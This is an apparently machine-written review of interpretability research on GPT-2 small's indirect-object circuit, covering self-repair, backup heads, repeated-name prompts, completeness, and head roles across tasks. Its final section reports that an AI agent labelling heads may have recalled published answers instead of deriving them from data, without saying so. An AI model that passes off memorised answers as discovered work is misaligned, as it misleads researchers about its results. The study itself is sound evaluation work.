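Some self-repair involves no attention heads. Rushing and Nanda studied it on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

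If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

One source is the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a scale $\sigma$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, $\sigma'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit $\ell$ changes by

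$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the repair. The same formula applies to a logit difference, so if $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, rescaling adds about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's usual difference of 3.56.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a stable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role in other models and on another task, where rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Neither figure comes from IOI prompts.

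The other source is a small number of MLP neurons that work like the negative heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. If the neuron stops subtracting anything when the head is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. In most cases, a few neurons in the last MLP did much of that layer's repair, but the neurons varied with the text. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

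Self-repair also varied from token to token, even for the same head. It could fully compensate for the head's removal on one token and barely compensate on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

### Removal as a point on a scale

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components respond to an earlier component's signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when that component is missing. A knockout tests only one signal strength, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually.

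To vary the strength, they use the same scale as in their test of the negative heads, where 1 is a component's normal activation and −1 its activation on a partner prompt with the two names exchanged. If $a$ and $a'$ are these two activations, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Zeroing a component's output, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with its value on another prompt all change the output by amounts that the data determine.

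This could explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found. On IOI prompts, replacing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with their averages gives a median dose close to 0. But the dose falls outside −1 to 1 for 40% of the prompt pairs with head 9.6, compared with 8% with head 9.9. Treating every prompt the same way in an experiment can therefore disturb the signal by very different amounts.

Ahmad and colleagues then measure how a later head responds. At each dose, they replace that head's output with its output on the partner prompt, where the name movers have the corresponding dose. The head's contribution, $E$, is the resulting fall in the logit difference. They claim that $E$ follows a straight line for doses $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, $E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$.

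A negative slope $\gamma$ means the head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A counterweight can still favor the right answer overall, because its overall effect also depends on $E_0$.

Their main test used a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. They then applied the method to GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of IOI prompts and changing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten of the heads they tested are in layers 10 and 11, where this change can reach them:

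| Head | Class | Slope $\gamma$ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup, according to Ahmad and colleagues | −0.058 | 0.005 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | no |
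| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | no |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven already oppose the name movers in an ordinary run. Removing the name movers ends that opposition. Of the other three, heads 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and head 11.10 has a curved response because it reads the name movers' output largely through head 10.7.

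As a check, Ahmad and colleagues applied the same fit to heads that the change can't reach, including 9.0 and 9.7, and found no reliable slopes. This result depends partly on the measurements at the normal dose. Without them, S-inhibition head 8.10 has a reliable slope despite being upstream of the name movers, and two of the reachable heads no longer have one. With a different reference for the measurements, all ten reachable heads have reliable slopes.

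The straight line is also only an approximation. The doses used to test it lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but don't rule out a gentle curve. Beyond a dose of −1, most heads depart from the line.

### What the dose scale leaves out

The law works best for the backup heads that least resemble name movers. Four backup heads attend mostly to IO and copy it. Of these, the law does not cover 9.0, 10.1 and 10.6 have no measurable slope, and 10.10 has a very small one. The backup heads with the steepest slopes are 11.2, which favors the wrong name in an ordinary run, and 10.2, which copies both names.

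Yet head 10.6 does respond to a knockout. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured its direct contribution to the logit difference as 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after removing the name movers. A randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero, at 0.01. Going from 1 to 0 on the dose scale should raise the contribution of 10.6 by only about 0.012. The two studies measure contributions differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Rescaling by a few percent also couldn't triple a contribution.

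A likely reason is that the dose changes which name the name movers favor, but not how much name information they write in total. Suppose they write 3 units of "Mary" and 1 of "John" on the original prompt, 1 of "Mary" and 3 of "John" on the partner prompt, and 2 of each at the midpoint. The total is 4 at every dose, whereas a knockout removes the specific names from their output. A head that copies less whenever some name has already been copied would respond to the knockout but hardly at all to the dose.

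Such a head would also fit the finding that the direction for "Mary" matters little to the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out whatever the two versions of a prompt have in common, and that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in an ordinary run and switch on only after a removal. Their account is therefore well supported for head 10.7 and plausible for 10.2 and 11.2, but it doesn't yet explain the heads that seem to fit the backup class best.

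### A role or a result of the knockout

Despite their name, backup name mover heads may not have a special function as spares. Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis is that many heads can do the same job, and each responds to a signal that the job still needs doing. The earliest of these heads does most of the job and changes the signal, so later heads do less. If a researcher removes the early head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

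Several findings support this view. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names on more general text with no heads knocked out. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names on IOI prompts too. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 overlaps strongly with the query directions of name mover 9.6 and backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, so all three may use the same signal to determine where to attend.

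The attention patterns support the same conclusion. In the intact model, head 10.6 already puts 0.29 of its attention on IO. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that attention patterns alone, with nothing removed, distinguish the known backup heads from control heads with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The backup heads also aren't unique in responding to the loss of a name mover. Name mover 10.0 compensates for 9.6 and 9.9, with a steeper slope than most of the backup heads. It is classed as a name mover because it has a large effect in the intact model, whereas heads were labeled as backups if their effects passed a threshold after name movers were knocked out.

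The backup heads are probably not a class in the way that the S-inhibition heads are. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 look like weaker name movers, and the other four have little in common beyond their effect after the name movers are knocked out. For most of the eight, "backup" is better understood as a description of what they do after the knockout.

Head 10.6 could still be an exception, since its contribution triples. One could test this by weakening the name movers' output in small steps, from its normal value to its average on prompts with three different names. Unlike exchanging the names, this would reduce the total amount of name copying. If the contribution of 10.6 rose steadily from the first step, the head would be responding to the name movers in ordinary runs as well. If its contribution stayed flat and then rose sharply, 10.6 would be a true backup.

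## How the heads behave when both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm drops every name that occurs more than once, so it gives no answer when the indirect object is also repeated. In "John and Mary went to the office. Mary had a good day. John gave a bottle of milk to", the second step removes both names. A human reader still expects "Mary", since John is the giver and Mary is the only other person mentioned. GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary" too, but less reliably than on ordinary prompts.

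The reasoning that predicts a failure has four premises:

1. The duplicate token and induction heads respond to the second "Mary" as they do to the second "John" (S2).
2. The S-inhibition heads bring both repetitions to the final "to" (END) with equal strength.
3. The name movers react by attending less to both names, by the same amount.
4. Nothing else in the model favors either name.

If all four premises were true, the logit difference would be about zero and the model would rank the wrong name higher about half the time. The model does much better, so at least one premise is false. The evidence counts mostly against the premise that the S-inhibition heads treat the two repetitions equally.

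### An extra sentence about Mary

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. To their usual templates, they added one of five short sentences about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". As a control, they put the subject's name in the same sentences instead, so that "John" occurs three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the IO name | S name preferred |
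|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The circuit correctly predicts that the sentence with a second "Mary" does more harm than the one with a third "John". The third "John" changes almost nothing, because the algorithm drops "John" either way, while the second "Mary" removes about two thirds of the logit difference. The remaining difference of 1.23 still makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as likely as "John", and the model gives the right name the higher probability on more than three quarters of the prompts.

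A similar drop in logit difference across all prompts could explain most of the errors, without a special group of prompts on which the circuit breaks down. If the logit differences are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation on the ordinary prompts is about 1.4. Lowering every logit difference by 2.32 would then make the model prefer the wrong name about 20% of the time, not far from the 23.4% that Wang and colleagues measured.

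Every added sentence contains at least one of the two names, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of adding a sentence. An extra sentence might weaken the preference for "Mary" by itself while the third "John" strengthens it, and the two effects would cancel out. But for the sentence alone to account for most of the drop, both effects would have to be large, with a third "John" adding about two points to the logit difference.

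Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2 on these prompts. Information about both repetitions can therefore reach END, as the argument for failure requires. Wang and colleagues don't report how the heads divide their attention, so the observation doesn't show that information about the two repetitions arrives with equal strength.

They also acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. This limits what the attack can confirm, because any account in which the model avoids repeated names predicts that repeating "Mary" will hurt performance, whichever heads are responsible.

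One correct answer is not evidence that the model is immune to the repetition. For example, when "Mary was happy" comes between the opening clause of the usual ABBA sentence and "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence. That leaves at most 11% for "John", so the logit difference is at least 2.1. The mean logit difference is 1.23 and the standard deviation is about 1.7 (the value that fits an error rate of 23.4%), so many prompts should score that high.

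### The circuit on its own

When the circuit's 26 heads run alone, they still favor "Mary", as the full model tends to. But some of the S-inhibition heads favor S2 over the second "Mary" far more strongly than they do in the full model, which researchers call S2 hacking. Head 8.10 is an exception and behaves the same way in both.

The definition of the circuit probably explains much of the discrepancy. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, so isolating it knocks them out at the second "Mary", replacing their output there with an average over prompts in which no name repeats. This removes most of the information that marks the second "Mary" as a repeated name but keeps it for the second "John".

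Under these conditions, the isolated circuit is performing something close to the ordinary task. Its success is weak evidence of how the full model handles two repeated names, because in the full model the detectors are active at both. A fairer test would keep the circuit's detectors active at the second "Mary" too. If the logit difference then fell to around zero, the full model would have to be relying on components outside the 26 heads.

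Head 8.10 may find S2 using something the isolation leaves intact, such as the token itself or its position in the sentence. The other S-inhibition heads seem to depend more on the signals that the detectors write. This would fit the patching results on ordinary prompts, where heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. However, those results cover all four S-inhibition heads together, so they don't show whether 8.10 differs from the others.

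### A repeat inside a place name

A second "Mary" reduces the model's performance much less when it is part of a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control is the same sentence with "Cedar Park". Over 128 such sentence pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 name pairs, the logit difference averaged only 0.23 lower with the repeated name than with the control. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt in 128.

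The drop varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The standard error is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.38. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the drop that Wang and colleagues found. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the 128 pairs share names and templates and so aren't independent.

The choice of names can greatly affect accuracy. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that the model preferred the wrong name on 1.35% of about 9 million ordinary prompts. The failures were concentrated in certain combinations, such as Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object. With only 16 pairs of names, one bad pair makes up more than 6% of the prompts, which is more than the entire error rate with "Cedar Park". The accuracies are therefore hard to compare with those from other experiments, but the drop of 0.23 is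 more reliable because both versions of each prompt name the same two people.

The attention patterns show where the argument for failure is wrong on these prompts. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", the duplicate token heads put an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the control. So they detect this repetition about as strongly as a repeated subject.

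The extra "Mary" mostly doesn't draw the S-inhibition heads' attention away from S2. One head's attention doesn't change at all, and two heads shift noticeably toward the extra "Mary" but still attend more to S2 on average. The name movers still attend mostly to the indirect object. These results measure only attention, without patching, so they don't show what the S-inhibition heads write or how much the shifts affect the answer.

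The negative name movers shift their attention toward the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers do. Copy suppression would explain this. Head 10.7 attends to tokens that the model is already predicting, so once the name movers have written "Mary", both mentions match. The name movers' queries depend on other cues, such as which side of "and" a name is on, and the "Mary" in "Mary Park" may not match them.

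The shift in attention from one mention of "Mary" to the other may not change the output much, because the strength of head 10.7's suppression depends on its total attention to the name. The head would lower the logit of "Mary" further only if the extra mention also drew attention away from other tokens.

### Detection before suppression

A model can also detect a repeated name long before it learns to avoid predicting it. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) followed the IOI task through 15 training runs from two model families. In every run, accuracy fell below chance before it recovered, meaning that the models preferred the repeated name for a time.

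During this phase, a simple linear classifier used Pythia-160M's activations at S2 to classify whether the name was a repeat with 99% accuracy, while the model's accuracy on IOI was 41%. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because a similar classifier reached roughly 89% before the model had any training.

Patching the activation at S2 with one from a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the bad phase, but lowered it by 4.13 after the model had recovered. Early in training, the repetition therefore pushes the model toward the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The S-inhibition heads have little measurable effect at that stage, but later they contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers do.

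This makes it risky to assume that every repetition GPT-2 small detects will lower the repeated name's logit, though it doesn't show what the model does with a second "Mary". If some of the early tendency to favor repeated names survives training, an extra "Mary" could raise the logit for "Mary" and partly offset the inhibition it causes.

### Why one repeat does ten times the damage

The drop of 2.32 with an extra sentence is about ten times the drop of 0.23 with a place name. The differences in prompts and controls between the two experiments seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. A better explanation starts with the information an S-inhibition head can receive about each "Mary".

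Attention reaches only backwards, so the word "Park" in "Mary Park" can't affect the vector at "Mary" or mark the name there as part of a place. Components at END can read "Park" from the position of "Park", but the keys and values at "Mary" would be the same if the sentence went on "went to Mary and asked for help".

The words before the name differ between the two prompts. In "Mary had a good day. John gave a bottle of milk to", each name follows a period and opens a sentence. If the S-inhibition heads respond to repeated names in subject position, "Mary" and "John" fit equally well. In the other prompt, the extra "Mary" follows "went to", and only "John" appears to be a subject.

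Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Head 8.6's bias toward repeated names would apply equally to the extra "Mary" in either prompt, so the head would need another cue to ignore the one in the place name.

The second "Mary" is 12 tokens before END in the example with the extra sentence and 7 tokens before END in the "Mary Park" example. A head that favored only nearby repetitions would therefore attend more to the second "Mary" in the "Mary Park" example. In both examples, S2 is closer to END than the extra "Mary" is, so a preference for recent names could still help the model avoid "John".

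The cleanest comparison would use the same templates and names for every variant: "Mary had a good day", "Alice had a good day", "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park". The sentence about Alice would show how much harm an extra sentence does when it repeats neither name. A variant such as "John, who knew Mary well, gave a drink to" would put the second "Mary" after S2, which would separate the effect of recency from that of grammar.

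### Whether the position signal can break the tie

When both names occur twice, the position signal doesn't identify which name's position the model should avoid, even though the two names are in different places. The second "Mary" also produces a position signal, which points to the first "Mary", so the model has signals for both names' positions.

The two position signals probably work against each other, since one steers the name movers away from the first name and the other steers them away from the second. If the S-inhibition heads take in both repetitions equally, these effects should roughly cancel. The two token signals, one against "John" and the other against "Mary", would cancel in the same way.

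The model can therefore succeed through either signal only if the S-inhibition heads take more from S2 than from the second "Mary". A rough calculation shows how large the imbalance would have to be. Let $a_S$ and $a_{IO}$ be the heads' attention to S2 and to the second "Mary", each as a fraction of their usual attention to S2. If both signals grow in proportion to attention, the linear fit for ordinary prompts (with its constant of 0.28) becomes

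$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.28 + 3.30\,(a_S - a_{IO})$$

On an ordinary prompt, $a_S = 1$ and $a_{IO} = 0$, which gives 3.58. To get 1.23, $a_S - a_{IO}$ must shrink to 0.29. If the total attention stays the same, 64% of it then goes to S2 and 36% to the second "Mary". A drop of 0.23 requires only about 3.5% of it to move from S2 to the second "Mary".

So a moderate preference for S2 would be enough to explain the results with an extra sentence, and a strong one would explain the results with "Mary Park". The calculation is only a guide, because Wang and colleagues tested the position signal at full strength in both directions but not in between. Checking the 64% would require measuring the heads' attention on the adversarial prompts.

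The 3.5% also looks low for "Mary Park", where two of the four heads shift noticeably. Something may be offsetting the damage, possibly the extra "Mary", because a name mover that attends to it still copies the right name. On ordinary prompts, a name mover can copy "John" from two positions but "Mary" from only one, and repeating "Mary" removes that disadvantage.

If the correct position signal dominates, the name movers can still use it. In sentences that name the indirect object second, the first "Mary" keeps the mark that Ge and colleagues found on names after "and". A later "Mary" can change only the query used to find that mark, not the mark itself.

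The account may differ when Mary comes first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the circuit separately for each prompt. For each important attention weight, their method removes the strongest contributions from earlier components until the weight falls below a threshold, then treats the removed contributions as the cause. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depend heavily on name order, and the same heads receive systematically different signals in different groups of prompts.

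An average over both name orders could therefore combine two mechanisms that respond differently to a second "Mary". In the examples with "Mary had a good day" and "Mary Park", Mary is the second name, so the mark after "and" is available. In the sentence that GPT-2 small completes with 89% confidence, she is the first, so the model can't depend on that mark alone.

Franco and colleagues' method would suit these prompts because it needs no comparison prompt. The knockouts and path patching in the original analysis rely on sentences with three different names, where nothing corresponds to the second mention of the indirect object. Tracing each prompt by itself could show why an S-inhibition head attends more to one repeated name than the other.

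## Whether a role belongs to a head

Head 9.9 is a name mover on IOI prompts, but it copies letters when GPT-2 small completes an acronym. Whether "name mover" is the right description depends on whether a class name describes what a head does on IOI prompts, what it does on all text, or what its weights are specialized for.

One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, if a head's OV circuit copied whatever the head attended to, the head would copy names on IOI prompts and other things on other text. Its weights would be specialized for copying, but not for names.

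### Whether the list of heads is complete

Good evidence supports most of the individual labels on IOI prompts. But a phrase like "the previous token heads" also implies that no other heads do that job, which is less certain.

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model. Their circuit is fairly faithful, since it keeps 87% of the whole model's logit difference.

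A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task, and either one is enough to perform it. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness, and will discover the omission only by removing that circuit and seeing that the model can still perform the task.

The test for this is called completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so this gap should be small:

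$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. Gaps of up to 3.09 appeared only when they built sets greedily, adding one head at a time from ten random candidates. A greedy search covers few sets, so the worst gap could be larger.

The smallest of the four sets that Wang and colleagues list contains both previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11), an induction head (5.5) and a negative name mover (10.7). Removing any one of these classes affects the circuit and the model about equally, so the disagreement between them must come from the combination. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why. The simpler circuit they used for comparison, which has no negative or backup heads, did worse on random sets and whole classes, but the two circuits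 had similarly large gaps under the greedy search.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also checks that every head on its list matters at least a little. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. Even with all the name movers and negative heads gone, removing either one lowers the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Other components can probably perform some of the same functions as the listed heads, and which components count as part of the circuit depends partly on a threshold. None of this shows that a listed head is mislabeled.

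### What the MLPs contribute

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the circuit, but the model can't do the task without them. Knocking out every MLP after the first results in a logit difference of −1.1, which makes "John" about three times as likely as "Mary".

MLPs can't move information from one position to another, but they can change what the heads read and process what the heads write. Path patching doesn't separate these effects from those of the heads. An apparent direct effect of an S-inhibition head on a name mover may therefore depend on an MLP between them.

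The −1.1 has more than one possible explanation. No single later MLP matters much, so their contribution could be spread over many layers. Or removing 11 MLPs at once might change the residual stream so much that the heads stop working normally, even if the MLPs do nothing specific to IOI. The negative sign is consistent with a model that still copies names but no longer avoids the repeated one, since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once.

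In other tasks, MLPs do part of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 32. In the published circuit for this greater-than task, the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 make the comparison.

### The IOI heads on a second task

If a role belongs to a head, it should still describe the head on a different task. Merullo and colleagues tested this with the colored-objects task in GPT-2 medium. A typical prompt gives a solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's color.

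"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" traced one circuit for IOI and one for a colored objects task by path patching, keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated word in both tasks, and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. On IOI, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. On colored objects, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the object being asked about to the last token. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about what random guessing among three colors would give.

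The inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) are also active on the colored objects task, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced each of these heads to split its attention evenly between the two wrong colors, as they did with negative mover head 19.1.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
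|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. Inhibition heads can write directly to the logits, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the gain.

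This intervention also requires knowing the right answer, but it shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the movers works for colors as well as names. What determines the inhibition heads' targets differs between the tasks. On IOI they attend to a repeated name, while here they attend to colors that mostly aren't repeated. Their role across both tasks is therefore to inhibit what they attend to, not specifically a repeated name.

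### What shared heads do and don't show

The 78% overlap is probably unusually high, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colored objects task for its apparent similarity to IOI. In the same model, the IOI circuit contains only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities. The overlap between IOI and colored objects also shrinks in larger models. The top ten heads by direct effect on each task have five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's top ten IOI heads still act as movers on both tasks.

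A shared head may also do different things in each task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that two tasks can use different features of one head, which still counts as overlap when circuits are made of whole heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that reused heads often produce different outputs on different tasks. The forced-attention experiment is therefore better evidence of a stable role than the overlap.

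GPT-2 small has circuits for acronyms and for the greater-than task that include several of the IOI heads. Haklay and colleagues list the published roles, which allow a direct comparison:

| Head | Role on IOI | Role on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | previous token | acronyms: pass information from each word to the next |
| 5.8 | induction (fuzzy) | acronyms: brings information about the words to the acronym |
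| 9.9 | name mover | acronyms: copies a capital letter |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | acronyms: copies a capital letter |
| 5.5, 6.9 | induction | greater-than: attend to the start year |

The roles of 5.5 and 6.9 look different in the two tasks but may come from a single operation. In the greater-than prompt, the last token is "17", and the token after the earlier "17" is "32". An induction head would attend to "32" for the same reason that it attends to "went" after the second "John". The S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to a name on IOI, while later MLPs use the number itself on greater-than.

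*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and finds that the components specific to one task or family of tasks are mostly attention heads in layers 7 to 11, with few in layers 3 to 6. This is consistent with earlier heads, such as 4.11 and 5.5, performing general operations. However, some heads fall below the threshold for any category, so an unlabeled head isn't necessarily general.

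In larger models, context can also change what a head responds to. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B three facts about connections between points and asked about one of them. At an early layer, they then added a vector that represents the instruction to read a different fact. The written prompt and the weights stayed the same, but the models answered from the other fact, and the same later heads responded to that fact.

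The heads' effects on one another changed too. Mohapatra and Bassett tried to predict a later head's response to a change in an earlier head, using measurements made with or without the added vector. Predictions based on measurements from the matching condition had 53.6% less error in Gemma than predictions based on an average of both, but only 5.0% less in Qwen.

### A survey of all 144 heads

Circuits can show only what heads do on tasks chosen for study. To find out what each head of GPT-2 small does in general, Kissane and colleagues used the features their sparse autoencoders learned from the attention layers.

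Each feature is a direction in the combined output of a layer's 12 heads, so it can be cut into 12 pieces, one per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the piece of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and inspected the texts on which those features are most active. All ten seemed closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting those heads as single-purpose would lower the figure to 85%.

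The features of the IOI heads range from an exact match with the class name to no visible connection:

| Head | IOI class | Most prominent features |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | previous token | all ten fit a previous token head |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | eight of ten fit a duplicate token head |
| 9.9 | name mover | copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 0.1 | duplicate token | the top six all concern the word "of" |
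| 7.9 | S-inhibition | phrases that give reasons, such as "because" |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | statements about physical or spatial properties |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | official titles |

Kissane and colleagues checked one head, the backup name mover 10.2, without relying on the autoencoders. Its autoencoder features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. To test this, they built a set of prompts for each task and knocked out the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks.

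Copying digits could be the same operation as copying names. Completing a web address is harder to explain that way, because the characters at the end of a shortened link look random and usually don't appear earlier in the text. The test compares only the 12 heads of one layer, but it is good evidence that head 10.2 performs at least two functions.

The survey is less precise because ten features are a small sample, and sorting them by share can hide a role that is spread over many features. Head 0.1 may be an example, since it has one of the three highest duplicate token scores on random tokens. The method also leaves out roles that several heads perform together. The features for head 7.9 deserve particular caution because the autoencoders for layers 7 and 8 poorly reproduce the model's behavior on IOI.

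The count also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text. Kissane and colleagues counted these as several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, but they note that one could call 5.10 a general context head. Similarly, head 9.9 has one job if that job is copying, but several if copying names and copying letters count separately. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence against narrow labels such as "name mover", but weaker evidence against broad ones such as "copies what it attends to".

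### What the weights are specialized for

A head's weights are the same on every prompt, so they may be the best place to look for a fixed role. The name movers' weights support a broad role. Elhelo and Geva found that these heads' OV circuits copy names reliably but also implement many other relations between words. Nothing in these results suggests that the weights are specialized for indirect objects.

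Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for classes in the connections between heads. Many of the 20 largest overlaps of each type link heads that belong to a class, including one from negative name mover 10.7 to the queries of 11.10. But they had added the heads with the highest previous token and induction scores to the original classes. The pattern is therefore as much evidence for general types of head as for the IOI circuit, and it is weak evidence about what any one connection carries.

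Haklay and colleagues tested the classes by exchanging weights. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately and defined the distance between the heads as

$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the swap changes the predicted probabilities. They then calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 if heads are much closer to their own class than to any other, and negative if they are closer to another class.

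On 40 IOI prompts, the published classes scored 0.21, while random groups of the same heads scored −0.28. The classes therefore reflect real similarities, although 0.21 is modest. The published classes for colored objects scored only 0.02.

The swap test exchanges weights but measures the effect only on IOI prompts, so two heads that are interchangeable there could behave quite differently on other text. The distance may also be small because neither head has much effect on those prompts, even if the two heads do different things.

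### Published labels as an answer key

Haklay and colleagues developed the swap test because they found problems with using published labels to grade an AI agent. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one head at a time. It looks at attention patterns, patches activations, proposes explanations and designs prompts to test them. A second model, GPT-5, then matches the agent's explanation to one published description. Across six circuits from earlier papers, the agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a version that received a fixed set of results and answered immediately.

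Some of the disagreements came from the labels. In the published IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, head 2.6 is labeled a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This is evidence against the label as a description of the head on all text, but it doesn't show what the head does on IOI prompts.

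A label can also misdescribe some heads on the task it was made for. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, a large class of heads supposedly retrieves the correct object. On 500 prompts for that task, the best head in this class attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, and the worst 2% of the time.

The agent can also claim too much in its own explanations. It described head 9.9 as identifying the human recipient of an action. That matches where the head attends on IOI prompts, but its role in acronyms doesn't involve recipients.

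An agent whose labels match the published ones may have recalled them rather than discovered them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it named all four S-inhibition heads and all three name movers, but wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token class. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognizing the task.

To test whether Claude was using the data, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was shuffled, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. Below 70%, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

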